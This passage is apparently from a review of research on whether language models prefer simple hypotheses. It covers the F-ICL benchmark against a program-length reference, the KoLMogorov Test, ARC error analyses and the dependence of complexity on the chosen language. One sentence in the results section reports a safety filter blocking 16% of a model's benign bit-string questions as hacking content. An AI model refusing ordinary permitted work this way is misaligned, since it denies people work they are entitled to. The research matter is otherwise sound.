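P(s) = (weight of the remaining programs that output s) / (weight of all the remaining programs).

Four programs are enough to show the calculation:

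| Program | Length in bits | Output for 0 | Output for 11 | Output for 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `+` | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| `>` | 6 | 00 | 11 | 10 |
| `><` | 8 | 00 | 11 | 10 |
| `[+]>` | 13 | 00 | 01 | 00 |

The task is to predict the output for 1. In the first example, 0 gives 00, which rules out `+`. The other three programs have weights of 128, 32 and 1, in units of 2^(−13). The two heaviest output 10, so the probability of 10 is 160/161, or 99.4%, and the probability of 00 is 0.6%. If a second example is added in which 11 gives 01, only `[+]>` is left, and the probability of 00 rises to 1.

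F-ICL does the same with its full list, after correcting for the machine's bias toward outputs with many 0s. Ozelim and Zenil use the resulting distribution as the reference against which they compare the models.

### Two tasks and one score

In each of the 120 induction tasks, a model receives up to eight examples of a hidden program's inputs and outputs and predicts the output for another input. It predicts again after every new example. In each of the 300 continuation tasks, the model receives one input and the beginning of the output, and gives the probabilities that the next bit is 0, that it is 1, and that the output has ended. The full outputs in these tasks are three to eight bits long.

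The induction reference used to test the models covers only programs of up to six instructions, and its weights include a penalty for long running times. When Ozelim and Zenil switched to all programs of up to 13 instructions and dropped the time penalty, the models' ranking by induction score stayed nearly the same (rank correlation 0.975).

The distance between a model's distribution p and the reference q is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

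JS(p, q) = ½ D(p‖m) + ½ D(q‖m),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and m is the average of p and q. It is 0 bits for identical distributions and 1 bit for distributions that have no outcome in common.

The score places a model's average distance, D, between two other distances. One is the distance U of someone typing 0, 1 and the end marker at random with equal probability. The other is the distance W of the worst possible predictor, which always puts all its probability on the outcome the reference considers least likely. If the model is closer to the reference than random typing is, its score is

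1 − D/(2U).

Otherwise its score is

½ × (W − D)/(W − U).

The worst predictor therefore scores 0, random typing scores ½, and the reference scores 1. The final score is the average of the scores on the two kinds of task.

Random typing is a stronger competitor than it may appear. Like the reference, it favours short outputs, giving each output of n bits a probability of (1/3)^(n+1). Ozelim and Zenil point out that it is also a mixture over programs, for a machine that can print symbols but has no loops.

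### Results for 105 configurations

Ozelim and Zenil tested 105 configurations, each a model run in a particular way. Only 81, covering 46 models, supplied the token probabilities that the score requires. Anthropic's interface has never provided them, for example, and Google's no longer does for Gemini models after version 2.5. The other 24 configurations have only accuracy results. The leading commercial models ran with extended reasoning turned off or kept low, so the results are little evidence of what they can do when they reason at length.

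The highest accuracy on the induction task with all eight examples was 92%. Three systems reached it: GPT-4o from May 2024, Grok 4.5, and a combination of two Claude models in which Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused. A safety filter blocked 16% of Fable 5's questions as possible hacking content, although they contained only bit strings. With eight examples, Fable 5 was right on 99% of the questions it answered. The average across all configurations was 62%. The reference was right on 98% of tasks after four examples and on all of them after five.

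Closeness scores were much lower. Of the 46 models, 45 scored below 0.5, so their distributions were farther from the reference than random typing was. The exception, gpt-oss-20b, scored 0.51. GPT-4o scored 0.43, and GPT-5.6 scored 0.33 even though its accuracy was 86%.

Larger models were more accurate but not detectably closer to the reference. Among 32 models of known size, from 0.8 to 675 billion parameters, the rank correlation between size and accuracy was 0.39. The correlation between size and the score for closeness to the reference was 0.10, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.26 to 0.43, so a moderate effect of size is still possible. Within the Qwen3.5 family, going from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters raised accuracy by 30 percentage points and the score by 0.04. Training to follow instructions lowered the score in both families that Ozelim and Zenil could check, from 0.47 to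 0.39 for Ministral 3 and from 0.45 to 0.31 for Qwen3.

Of the wrong answers, 41% copied an output from one of the examples, and this share rose to 70% when the model was given all eight examples. Nearly half of all wrong answers had the wrong length. Only 2.8% matched the most likely output under the reference, so the errors don't look like the result of too strong a preference for simplicity.

### Right answers with the wrong probabilities

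Accuracy depends only on a model's most likely prediction, whereas the score depends on all its probabilities. Suppose that at some point in an output the reference gives 0 a probability of 0.55, 1 a probability of 0.35, and the end of the output 0.10, while a model gives them 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. Both give 0 the highest probability, so they would be equally accurate. But the model's distance from the reference is 0.22 bits, compared with 0.07 for random typing and 0.76 for the worst predictor, which gives the end of the output a probability of 1. The model would score 0.39 on this prediction.

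A model can also be too unsure. After eight examples, the models gave the correct output an average probability of 58%, while the reference gave it 99.9%. A model that gives the correct output a probability of 58% still ranks it first.

Accuracy and score differ partly because they cover different predictions. The 92% accuracy is for induction with all eight examples, while the score also includes predictions from few or no examples, and half of it comes from continuation. On induction alone, the average score over all numbers of examples was 0.41, and one of the 81 configurations scored above ½. With at least seven examples, the average was 0.49, and 25 configurations scored above ½. More examples bring the models closer to the reference, although the average never reached ½.

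### Should a model match this reference?

The prompts mention a fixed program but not machine F, the weighting by length, or the limits on size and time, so the models could not identify the reference. A model may therefore reason well from a different starting assumption, as in the test with self-undoing functions by Dalal and colleagues. Ozelim and Zenil accept this objection and propose to repeat the experiment with prompts that describe the machine and the prior, but have not yet done so.

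Task selection is a more serious problem for the continuation results. Most outputs are very short under the program-length prior, but Ozelim and Zenil chose equal numbers of outputs for each length from three to eight bits. After two bits, the reference assigns an average probability of 82% to the output having ended, although every output in the test is longer than that. A model is therefore penalized for correctly predicting that the output continues.

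As a result, the reference predicts the test outputs badly. Its average log-loss is 2.65 bits per symbol, compared with 1.59 for random typing, and 39 of 80 configurations did better than the reference. A low score therefore means only that a model's probabilities differ from the reference's, not that the model predicts these outputs badly.

Whether the output has ended accounts for 89% of that difference. Ozelim and Zenil repeated the comparison using only the probabilities of 0 and 1, leaving out the end marker. The distances were much smaller, but 69 of the 80 configurations were still farther from the reference than random typing was, so the main result holds. The new ranking of the models had a correlation of only 0.18 with the original, so the findings about model size and instruction training are mostly about when models predict that an output will end.

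Models' predictions about endings may depend as much on the prompt as on anything to do with programs. The end marker was a full stop, which chat models often produce for other reasons. When Ozelim and Zenil replaced it with the letter x, the distance changed in four of the five models they tried, by up to 0.24 bits, more than the distance of random typing.

It's also unclear how high a predictor can score without access to the reference. A fixed table of how often each output occurs scored 0.60, more than any model, but Ozelim and Zenil built the table from the reference. Two simple predictors that only count the symbols they have been given scored 0.41 and 0.45, about the same as the better models. No system without access to the reference has clearly scored higher than random typing.

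### Do the results hold for other priors?

Ozelim and Zenil address the possibility that the models average over programs in a different language by using limits that apply to many priors at once. The first limit is the dominance property, which means that a rival mixture that gives the reference a weight of w can fall at most log₂(1/w) bits behind it. In the continuation tasks, 30% of the models' predictions for complete outputs were more than 10 bits behind the reference, which a rival mixture could only be if it gave the reference a weight below 1/1,024. For 19% of the predictions, the gap was more than 20 bits, which would require a weight below about one in a million.

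The second limit doesn't involve the reference's predictions. Suppose a predictor is a mixture of deterministic programs and gives the true program weight w. The true program has no loss on its own output, so by the same property the predictor's total log-loss is at most log₂(1/w).

A weight of 1/1,024 limits the predictor's total loss to 10 bits, even on an endless output. Each wrong first choice adds at least one bit to the loss, so the predictor can make at most ten. Any Bayesian predictor of this kind must therefore eventually stop losing appreciable amounts, whichever language it uses.

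Ozelim and Zenil applied this limit to 23,998 complete outputs from 80 configurations. The models lost more than 10 bits on 87% of the outputs and more than 20 bits on 39%. Ten bits is a small allowance, because the reference, which is an exact Bayesian mixture by construction, itself loses about 17 bits per output (6.5 predictions on average, at 2.65 bits each). The longest programs in the class are 37 bits long, so a predictor could lose 37 bits on one of their outputs and still be averaging over programs as intended.

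A better test is whether the losses shrink as the output gets longer. From the fifth to the eighth bit, the models still lost an average of 2.3 bits per step, but 1.7 of those came from predicting whether the output had ended. The loss on the output bits themselves was 0.6 bits per step and was falling, as a Bayesian mixture's would.

The reply to the objection about priors is therefore mathematically sound, but little data supports it. On outputs of thousands of symbols, a model that kept losing one bit per symbol would soon exceed any reasonable allowance, but outputs of at most eight bits can rule out only priors that give the true program a fairly large weight. Ozelim and Zenil acknowledge this and don't claim to have excluded every rival.

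The limits also don't apply to the induction task, because the model is never told the correct answer to the question it keeps answering. As the number of examples grew, models lost a correct answer about once for every two they gained, while the reference lost one for every nine. Losing a correct answer can be rational. Suppose three programs have weights of 50%, 30% and 20%, the last is the true one, and the first and last both predict A while the second predicts B. The predictor correctly answers A. If the next example rules out the first program, B leads by 60% to 40%, and the predictor answers incorrectly until a later example rules out the second program. The reference always recovered by the last example, but in 24% of the cases where a model had been right at some point, its final answer was wrong.

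### Networks trained on random programs

General language models learn from text, so there was little reason to expect their probabilities to match machine F's. *Learning Universal Predictors* describes networks that Google DeepMind researchers trained for roughly this purpose. The training data came from random programs in BrainPhoque, a seven-instruction language that closely resembles F. Each program ran for up to 1,000 steps and produced up to 256 symbols.

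If coin tosses generate the programs, a network that reproduces the frequencies of their outputs averages over programs, weighted by the program-length prior. In practice, the researchers drew programs less uniformly, which made interesting ones 137 times as common. They proved that, under mild conditions, this amounts to using a program-length prior for a different universal machine.

Larger networks had lower losses, and all of them did better than an upper bound on the loss of the exact average over programs, based on a shortened version of the program that generated each sequence. This is a real achievement because the networks never saw that program. But the bound counts only one program, while many others may produce the same sequence, so the exact average would do better than the bound too. Sampling programs provides plenty of training data but doesn't reveal the total weight of all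 the programs that produce a given output, so nobody knows how far these networks were from the exact average.

Exact predictions can be computed for a simpler source, in which the number of earlier symbols that affect the next one varies. The largest transformer's predictions nearly matched them within the training length of 256 symbols. LSTMs did best on sequences of 1,024 symbols, where transformers failed. Transformers trained on random programs did only a little better than guessing on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings.

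Ozelim and Zenil suggest testing a network of this kind on F-ICL. A high score would show that a predictor can approach the reference without access to it.

A network that performs almost perfectly on average could still be far from exact inference on particular programs. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) study a predictor whose expected total log-loss on the training distribution is at most η bits above the minimum. Its extra squared error, averaged over all programs, is at most about 0.7η. But for a single program with weight w, the extra error can be as large as η/w, up to a constant factor. Since w is about 2^(−K) for a program of complexity K, the possible extra error doubles with each additional bit of complexity.

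The proof constructs such a predictor. Suppose a program has a weight of 2^(−20), and its output begins with a string that opens about one in a million training sequences. The predictor matches the exact average except that, after this opening, it treats the next 10,000 bits as coin tosses. This adds at most one bit of loss per prediction, but only in one sequence out of a million, so the expected loss rises by less than 0.01 bits. On this program's own output, the squared error over those 10,000 predictions totals 5,000, whereas the exact average's total would be at most 14.

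The proof describes a worst case and doesn't show that trained networks fail in this way. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, losses grew with program length, but they would also grow with the exact average. The proof does mean that good average performance on random programs doesn't guarantee good performance on the complex ones, which are rare in the training data.

Changing the machine can have a similar effect. If program lengths on two machines differ by up to c bits, switching between them can multiply the part of the error bound that depends on η by 4^c, which is about a million for c = 10. Li and Teng's remedy is to train more often on the tasks that matter. If a family of tasks makes up a share λ of the training data, the extra error averaged over that family is at most of the order of log(1/λ) + η/λ. If λ is 1% and η is again 0.01 bits, the second term is 1, however rare the family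 was originally.

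## Do models write the shortest program or state the simplest rule?

F-ICL measures how a model spreads its probability over possible outputs, but doesn't require the model to state a rule. Other tests require the model to write a program or state a hypothesis in words. Researchers can check whether the answer is correct and compare its length with that of a known short answer.

A model may give a long answer only because it failed to find a shorter one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that on each attempt a model has a 2% chance of writing the shortest program for a sequence, and otherwise writes a program that copies the sequence out in full. If it answers once, it will almost certainly give the long program. If it makes 100 attempts and keeps the shortest correct one, it has an 87% chance of giving the short program. Only the amount of search differs between the two cases. To test whether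 the model prefers shorter programs, an experiment would have to show it both programs and ask it to choose.

Short programs can be very hard to find. Silva (2026), in *The program is still there*, studies searches that learn about a candidate program only from its score, meaning how much of the sequence it reproduces. Suppose κ parts of a program must all change together before the score improves, each part has d possible values, and m of the combined changes are improvements. In the worst case, the search must score a number of candidates at least proportional to

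(d − 1)^κ / m.

In one family of programs, 20 parts are each set to 0 or 1, and every combination except the correct one scores zero. A search that uses only the scores needs about 524,000 attempts on average. Someone who looks at the sequence can work out all 20 values from its first term with a little arithmetic. A language model is also given the sequence, so Silva's bound doesn't apply to it directly. But if the model misses the pattern, it can do little but guess.

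### The KoLMogorov Test

Yoran, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Kolmogorov Test*, gave models sequences of up to 128 bytes and asked for the shortest program that prints each one. The natural sequences came from speech recordings, Wikipedia text and human DNA. The researchers also made synthetic sequences with a restricted language. It can list numbers, count up in steps, repeat, reverse or filter a sequence, and join or interleave two sequences, but it has no recursion.

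Each line of a program in this language calls one function, and its size is the number of bits needed to name the function and its inputs. One example sequence has 74 bytes, or 592 bits. It starts with 22 irregular numbers, which take 181 bits to list. The rest consists of three runs of evenly spaced numbers and a repeat of an earlier stretch, and the whole program takes 320 bits. Gzip can't shrink the sequence.

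General-purpose models wrote Python instead. Yoran and colleagues compressed each correct program with gzip and divided its size by the size of the gzipped sequence, so a ratio below 1 means the program compresses the sequence better than gzip does.

| Data | GPT-4o: correct | GPT-4o: size ratio | Llama 3.1 405B: correct | Llama 3.1 405B: size ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit audio | 69.5% | 1.34 | 35.6% | 1.66 |
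| 8-bit audio | 36.4% | 1.43 | 15.0% | 1.66 |
| Audio features | 83.8% | 1.33 | 29.6% | 1.58 |
| DNA | 50.3% | 1.73 | 24.8% | 2.06 |
| Text | 54.2% | 1.94 | 6.5% | 3.17 |
| Synthetic | 44.7% | 1.65 | 33.3% | 2.18 |

GPT-4o did better on most of the natural data than on synthetic sequences with clear patterns because it mostly copied the natural data. Yoran and colleagues read samples of 25 correct programs and found that over 95% of those for natural data just repeated the input, sometimes in several pieces, compared with 20% for synthetic data. Accuracy on the natural data therefore mainly measures how carefully the model copies.

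Copying may be close to the best answer for some natural sequences. Gzip makes 128-byte sequences of 16-bit audio, audio features and DNA larger, and nobody knows their shortest programs. The synthetic sequences are a better test because each comes with a known program. Both models failed on more than half of them, often through slips such as repeating a number too many or too few times.

The size ratios are harder to interpret because gzip compresses short Python programs poorly, and the choice of encoding can change the ratios a lot. Yoran and colleagues found that one set of programs in their restricted language took up 5.26 times as much space as the original sequences when stored as plain text, but only 0.59 times as much when compressed with gzip.

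Training greatly improved performance on synthetic data. After training on a million pairs of programs and sequences, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved 92.5% of new synthetic sequences, and its correct programs averaged 0.56 times the size of the gzipped sequences. Counting failures as uncompressed sequences, its overall compression rate was 0.38, compared with 0.59 for gzip applied to all the data at once. It solved at most 0.1% of sequences from natural data. The synthetic result is weak evidence of a built-in preference for short programs, because Yoran and colleagues had built that preference into the training data. Their generator favoured short programs, and when several programs produced the same sequence, they kept only the shortest.

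The newest model tested was o1-mini, which reasons before answering. It averaged 57.2% accuracy on a smaller sample, compared with 56.5% for GPT-4o. These are all 2024 models, so the scores are a poor guide to what models can do in late 2026.

SuperARC, a 2025 benchmark by Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, also tests whether models can continue sequences and write programs that generate them. It estimates complexity with the Coding Theorem and Block Decomposition Methods instead of gzip. Its developers concluded that newer language models brought only incremental progress, probably through memorising more training data. They also report that a system based on the two methods outperformed the language models on short binary sequences. That system had a large advantage because most of the Coding Theorem Method's search through small machines was done before the test.

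### Simple hypotheses in invented worlds

A rule can also be a statement in words. Sun and Saparov describe invented worlds in which, for example, Amy, Pamela and Jerry are all "dalpists" and are all rainy. The model has to propose hypotheses that explain the observations, and the best answer here is that all dalpists are rainy. In harder questions, the categories form a tree of up to four levels and several facts are missing.

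An answer has weak accuracy if it explains every observation, and strong accuracy if it exactly matches the simplest set of hypotheses. Sun and Saparov also score its quality:

quality = (average uses per proposed hypothesis) / (average uses per hypothesis in the simplest set).

A hypothesis is used once each time it appears in the proof of an observation. The hypothesis about all dalpists has three uses, one for each person. A model could instead offer "Amy is rainy", "Pamela is rainy" and "Jerry is rainy", which have one use each, so the quality is 1/3. An answer that leaves any observation unexplained scores 0.

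The formula counts hypotheses rather than measuring their length, which is reasonable because they all have similar short forms. It also matches human judgement fairly well. When three people chose the best of three answers to each of 100 questions, its choice matched the majority's 79% of the time, compared with 51% for a rule based on length alone.

Every model was more than 80% accurate with one missing fact and a one-level tree. When several facts were missing, accuracy for all models but GPT-4o fell from over 80% with one level to below 50% with two. The increase in missing facts, from 3 to 3.5 on average, is too small to explain this drop. If a model is 80% accurate on three facts and its errors are independent, it gets each fact right about 93% of the time and should still be about 77% accurate on 3.5.

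A revised version of the study adds o3 and GPT-5.4. Both did better than Llama 3 70B, and weak accuracy was often nearly perfect on the shallower trees. Strong accuracy was clearly lower and fell faster as the trees got deeper. The newer models therefore often explained all the observations without giving the simplest explanation. Common mistakes included adding unnecessary hypotheses and repeating observations as if they were explanations.

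This gap is better evidence about parsimony than a drop in label accuracy, because the longer explanations were correct. But the sample prompts include an instruction to explain all the observations, not to use as few hypotheses as possible. The simplest hypothesis is also the most general, so the score penalises a model for limiting its hypotheses to the subcategories in the observations. Asking the models for the fewest hypotheses would show how much of the gap arises because they don't search for a shorter answer.

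### Are wrong rules too simple?

On ARC, a set of visual pattern puzzles, a wrong answer can reveal which rule someone used. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, analysed 6,261 different wrong answers from people. For each puzzle, they started with a program that solves it and had a language model change a few lines. If the changed program produced the person's wrong answer, they kept it and removed any lines that no longer affected the output. They found at least one such program for about half of the errors.

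In one puzzle, the correct rule is to try eight rotations and reflections of a pattern and pick the one that fits the surrounding cells. Some people's answers match a program that always uses the same reflection, which doesn't need 14 lines of the original program.

The method can shorten a program but never lengthen it, so LeGris and colleagues ran the same procedure on correct answers as a control. On the puzzles with human-written solutions, the programs for people's errors were 19.1% shorter than the originals and the control programs were 5.2% shorter, a difference of 13.9 percentage points. On a second set of puzzles, whose solutions a language model had written, the difference was 21.5 points.

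Models showed a similar effect on 56 puzzles where people and every model setting made errors:

| Model | Accuracy on all 400 puzzles | Error programs shorter than controls by |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 11.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b, high effort | 72.3% | 18.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b, medium effort | 51.0% | 23.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, low effort | 25.0% | 29.3% |

LeGris and colleagues measure length in lines of code. Each line contains one function call, so the line count is close to the number of operators in an expression tree. This measure treats all functions as equally simple, even though some of the 160 in the language do much more than others. The result also depends on how the original program is written.

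A more serious weakness of the control is that even random mistakes might look like simplification. A program for a wrong answer can leave out essential steps of the original, but a program for the correct answer must keep nearly all of them. A better control would use wrong answers produced by random changes to the original programs. LeGris and colleagues already have much of the material, because they also generated 16.7 million programs by changing single lines.

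Most of the errors also don't involve choosing between two rules that fit the evidence. Of the human errors for which LeGris and colleagues found a program, only 1.7% matched a rule that fits all the examples in the puzzle, 20.9% matched a rule that fits some of them, and the rest matched rules that fit none. The researchers suggest that people and models settle for a rule that seems good enough when a better one would take too much effort to find. The gpt-oss-120b results support this, since the model's errors matched simpler programs when it had less time to reason.

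Limited search could therefore explain both the overly long programs in the KoLMogorov Test and the overly simple rules on ARC. In the KoLMogorov Test, a model that misses the pattern in a sequence can still be fully accurate by copying the sequence into its program. Copying doesn't work on ARC, because the model has to apply its rule to a new grid.

### When a model can run code and search

Letting a model run its code can catch mistakes but doesn't guarantee better answers. Yoran and colleagues trained a small model with the result of each line of code shown beside it. Accuracy on audio features rose from 6.5% to at most 8.7%, but accuracy on synthetic data fell from 86.6% to below 78%. The training examples contained only correct programs, so none showed how to repair a faulty one.

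In code golf, programmers compete to write the shortest working program, so their solutions provide a human standard for comparison. *CodeGolf Bench* (Padwal, 2026) took up to ten attempts per problem from early-2025 models and ranked each model's best attempt against human solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, beating about 71% of human solutions on average across Python and C++. Failed programs count as 0%, and a single attempt by this model worked only 38% of the time in Python and 25% in C++. The ranking therefore depends on both how short a model's programs are and how often they work.

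A more extensive search gives better results. NeurIPS's *The 2025 Google Code Golf Championship* asked contestants for short Python programs that solve ARC puzzles. The contest covered 400 puzzles and scored entries by length, according to *ARC-GEN* (2025). *Golfing ARC-AGI with a Evolutionary Agentic Loop* (2025) describes the system that finished 19th, in which a language model proposed code, ran it on test cases and received any errors. The system saved working programs and included some of them in later prompts to help the model generate new ideas.

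On the first puzzle, the team's best program had 61 bytes and the best public one had 58. On another, the team's system shortened its program from 168 bytes to 111, compared with a best of 99. Saving the last byte or two usually required a completely different approach, the kind of obstacle Silva describes, where several parts have to change at once. The team also supplied a list of tricks and wrote some solutions by hand, so the results can't be credited to the model alone.

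In a system like this, the preference for short programs comes from the rule that keeps the shortest one, and the model only has to propose good candidates. Search can also work without a language model. Silva's own system found programs that were shorter than the data and correctly predicted further terms for 2,383 of 3,914 sequences, though many of these were duplicates. With each sequence counted once, it solved 606 of 2,095.

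Shorter programs may also help an agent act well. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, had coding agents play 25 games from ARC-AGI-3, in which the player has to discover the rules. The agents wrote programs to model each game, and some were regularly prompted to replace special cases with general rules. The prompted agents scored higher in three of four comparisons, all except the one with the weakest model setting. Each version of the agent played each game only once, so small differences could be due to chance. The score also measures progress in the game rather than program length. A newer model, gpt-5.6-sol, completed every level at its highest effort setting without being prompted to simplify or required to keep a program of the game.

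## Does the result depend on the language chosen to measure complexity?

In the KoLMogorov Test, the size of a program depended heavily on how the researchers stored it. Changing the language can also reverse which of two sequences is measured as more complex.

The squares 0, 1, 4, 9 are simpler than the alternating sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 in the arithmetic language, but more complex in the language of repeated blocks. In the arithmetic language, i × i produces the squares with one operator. The alternating sequence needs at least two operators, and i // (2 × (i // 2) + (2 // 2)) produces it with five. In the language of repeated blocks, the alternating sequence needs a block of only two terms. The squares never repeat, so their block is as long as the sequence.

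| First eight terms | Operators in the arithmetic language | Length of the repeated block |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | 1 | 8 |
| Alternating | More than 1 (5 are enough) | 2 |

If a model gave the alternating sequence higher probability, one researcher could report a preference for the simpler sequence and another a preference for the more complex one, both from the same data.

### The invariance theorem

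For universal languages, there is a limit to such disagreements. The invariance theorem states that for any two universal languages U and V there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c.

The proof uses the same interpreter argument that makes restricted complexity an upper bound on K, but in both directions. With an interpreter for V written in U, K_U(x) is at most K_V(x) plus the interpreter's length. An interpreter for U written in V gives the same inequality with U and V swapped, and c is the length of the longer interpreter.

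The theorem requires both languages to be universal. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, describes a machine that copies its input to its output. It can produce any string, but it needs n bits of input to print n zeros. A second machine prints zeros without any input. The gap is n bits, which grows with the length of the string, so no constant can bound it. The same happens with the squares, which need one operator at any length in the arithmetic language but a block of n terms in the other. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for the restricted languages used in most experiments.

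Even between universal languages, the constant can swamp the differences between short objects. Suppose that x is simpler than y in U, but y is simpler than x in V. Then

K_U(y) ≤ K_V(y) + c < K_V(x) + c ≤ K_U(x) + 2c.

So two languages can rank x and y differently only if the complexities differ by less than 2c. With a hypothetical constant of 200 bits, the order can't change once the difference reaches 400 bits. The sequences in the GPT-3 experiment had 30 digits, which take about 100 bits to write out in full, so no two of them could differ in complexity by that much. Ozelim and Zenil have the same problem with machine F, whose longest programs in F-ICL take 37 bits. They think a translation constant could plausibly be about that large, and accept that the theorem doesn't guarantee their results would hold in another language.

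Sterkenburg points out that the meaning of "up to a constant" depends on whether the languages or the sequence is chosen first. For two fixed languages, the difference in measured complexity per symbol shrinks towards zero as the sequence grows. A constant of 200 bits, for example, comes to 0.0002 bits per symbol over a million symbols. But if the sequence is fixed first, the difference can be arbitrarily large, depending on which languages are then chosen.

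A string's complexity can depend heavily on the language. For example, given an irregular string of a million bits and any universal language, we can define a new language in which the program 0 prints that string, and a 1 followed by any program from the old language runs that program. The new language is still universal, and the shortest program for any other string is at most one bit longer than before. The shortest program for the irregular string is now one bit long instead of about a million.

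The probabilities in Solomonoff induction depend on the machine in the same way. According to Ebtekar and colleagues, Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showed in 2015 that universal priors can have any distribution over sequences of a given finite length. Young, citing the same work, says that a bad enough choice of machine makes the bound on prediction errors arbitrarily large. This problem can affect every experiment on short sequences.

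### Simplicity after the fact

A critic can even argue that any model has a simplicity bias if the language is chosen after seeing the model's probabilities. Suppose a model gives four strings the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. If we assign them the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111, which have lengths of 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits, the model's probability halves with each extra bit, exactly as under a program-length prior. The model would have a perfect simplicity bias in this code whatever the strings are, even if the most probable were 0110100 and one of the least probable were 0000000.

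The choice of language can also change which rule is simpler. Ebtekar and colleagues compare f(x) = x with a cubic rule, x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9, taking the remainder after division by 19 in both cases. A straight-line rule has two coefficients with 19 possible values each, so there are 361 such rules and naming one takes 8.5 bits. A general cubic has four coefficients and takes 17 bits. However, there are also only 361 rules of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b. In a language that describes only those rules, the cubic takes 8.5 bits and f(x) = x cannot be described. The second language feels like cheating because Ebtekar and colleagues built it from a cubic that they had fitted to the data. Apart from that history, they find no formal difference between the two languages.

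Sterkenburg applies the argument to claims about Solomonoff induction. For any predictor that runs on a computer, one can design a universal machine that emulates only that predictor within a given limit on computation. With that machine and limit, the predictor counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction. So claiming that a language model approximates Solomonoff induction is almost uninformative without specifying the machine.

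The theory also favours short programs less clearly than it seems to. Sterkenburg notes that sources of random programs other than a fair coin, such as a biased coin, yield exactly the same class of universal priors. With a biased coin, two programs of equal length can have different weights.

### Fixing the language before the test

The argument fails if the researcher chooses the language before seeing the model's probabilities, because the claim can then turn out to be false. Suppose an experiment has five levels of complexity and accuracy is unrelated to complexity. The five averages will still fall in perfect order by chance once in 120 times. A researcher who tries 20 unrelated languages and reports the best one will find a perfect order about 15% of the time. With enough languages, a perfect order is nearly certain to appear, so finding one is not evidence of simplicity bias.

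The choice of language also needs a reason that doesn't come from the results. Zhou and colleagues based RASP-L on the operations of a transformer. Wang modelled the grammar for the "bnik" rules on earlier research into words such as "most" and "few". Neither reason shows that the language is the right one, but both languages led to predictions that could have been wrong. One prediction from RASP-L was wrong, as Hong found no relationship between a task's depth in RASP-L and how hard it was to learn.

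Sterkenburg is sceptical of such reasons when they are meant to single out the best universal machine, because they "look suspiciously like arguments for particular inductive biases". That is a serious problem for justifying Solomonoff induction, but it seems much less serious for measurement, where the aim is to find out which bias a model has. It still limits what a positive result means. The GPT-3 experiment can show that a model favours sequences with short arithmetic formulas, but concluding that it favours simple sequences in general needs evidence from other languages.

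Ebtekar and colleagues measure how accessible something is from the information a learner already has, rather than its absolute simplicity. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but someone with internet access can retrieve it with one short command. Similarly, a learner with a store of interpreters can switch languages by giving the address of another interpreter. Picking one of 1,024 interpreters takes 10 bits, plus a fixed number of bits for the lookup, rather than the bits needed to write out a whole interpreter.

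This makes the constant much smaller, but 10 bits is still more than two operators take up in the arithmetic language, so the order of short sequences would remain undetermined. For trained models, Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that the store could include the training data or the model's own weights. That may be a good way to describe what the model will learn next, but it would make a test for simplicity bias circular, because the measure would no longer be independent of the model.

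The strictest standard is to accept only claims that hold for every universal machine. In *Realism about the external world*, McQueen and Müller (2026) apply this standard to a theory in the philosophy of physics, but hardly any finding about a 30-digit sequence would meet it.

### "More than" and "less than"

In Wang's grammar, "more than half" and "less than half" each use two operators. If complexity were all that mattered, a model should learn them equally well. Wang tested such rules, with different fractions, on five versions of the language model K2-65B saved at different stages of training. For each fraction, the test used 200 examples with the answer yes and 200 with the answer no. Average accuracy was higher for "more than" in all five versions, and the gap tended to be larger in the earlier ones.

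People show a similar asymmetry. Wang cites experiments by Agmon and colleagues in which people took longer with "less than" sentences and could make more mistakes. Agmon and colleagues suggest that "less than" contains a hidden negation, so people process it as "not more than".

Small changes to the grammar would bring the measure into line with the results. The < operator would have to be removed, rather than the > operator, as Wang proposes. "Less than half" would then become "not more than half" (ignoring the case of exactly half), which takes three operators. The grammar would also need a "not", which it currently lacks, and a rule that the number Alice has always comes first. Without that rule, x < 10 could be rewritten as 10 > x, a form that Wang uses elsewhere, and its measured complexity would stay the same.

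Changing the grammar in this way because of the K2-65B results, and then citing those results as evidence of simplicity bias, would be fitting the language to the results after seeing them. Wang recognises part of the problem, noting that the main experiments would have to be rerun under the new grammar and might come out differently. The alternative is to keep the grammar and accept that something besides complexity affects learning.

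New data could still support the revised grammar. "More than 12 and more than half" and "fewer than 12 and less than half" both take four operators in the current grammar. In the revised grammar, the first would still take four, but the second would take at least five. If models learned the two equally well, the revision would be wrong.

Other choices of operator matter far more. Wang points out that the grammar has no operator for remainders, so the rule "an even number" has to list every case. For numbers up to 100, that takes about a hundred operators, compared with two if the grammar had a remainder operator. Because "even" counts as complex in the present grammar, no experiment using it could find that models learn "even" easily because it is simple.

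### Machine F's preference for zeros

Machine F has a similar quirk. Every cell outside the input starts as 0, and turning a 0 into a 1 takes an instruction. Outputs with many zeros therefore have shorter programs, and under the program-length prior the first output bit is 1 with probability only 0.278. Starting the tape with 1s would be an equally valid choice and would make 1s more likely instead.

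Ozelim and Zenil removed the preference by adding one bit to the front of every program. If the bit is 0, the program runs as usual. If it is 1, the machine flips every bit of the input, runs the program, and flips every bit of the output. Writing s̄ and x̄ for the flipped versions of s and x, the new probability of output s for input x is

½ [P(s | x) + P(s̄ | x̄)].

For the first bit, the two halves give probabilities of 0.278 and 0.722, which average to exactly one half. An output now takes one bit more than the shorter of the two routes. If a string takes 20 bits directly and its flipped version takes 14, both take 15 on the new machine. There are twice as many programs, each with half the weight, so the total weight stays the same. The result is itself a machine, not just an average of two sets of results.

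The correction matters because a model might write 0 more often than 1 for reasons unrelated to programs, and the original machine would have rewarded it for that. Ozelim and Zenil also tested whether the models treat the two symbols alike by including every task in a normal and a flipped version. A solver that had worked out the rule would flip its answer too, but the median model did so for only 52% of the pairs. The models therefore treat the two symbols differently, even though the reference doesn't.

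### What a careful study can check

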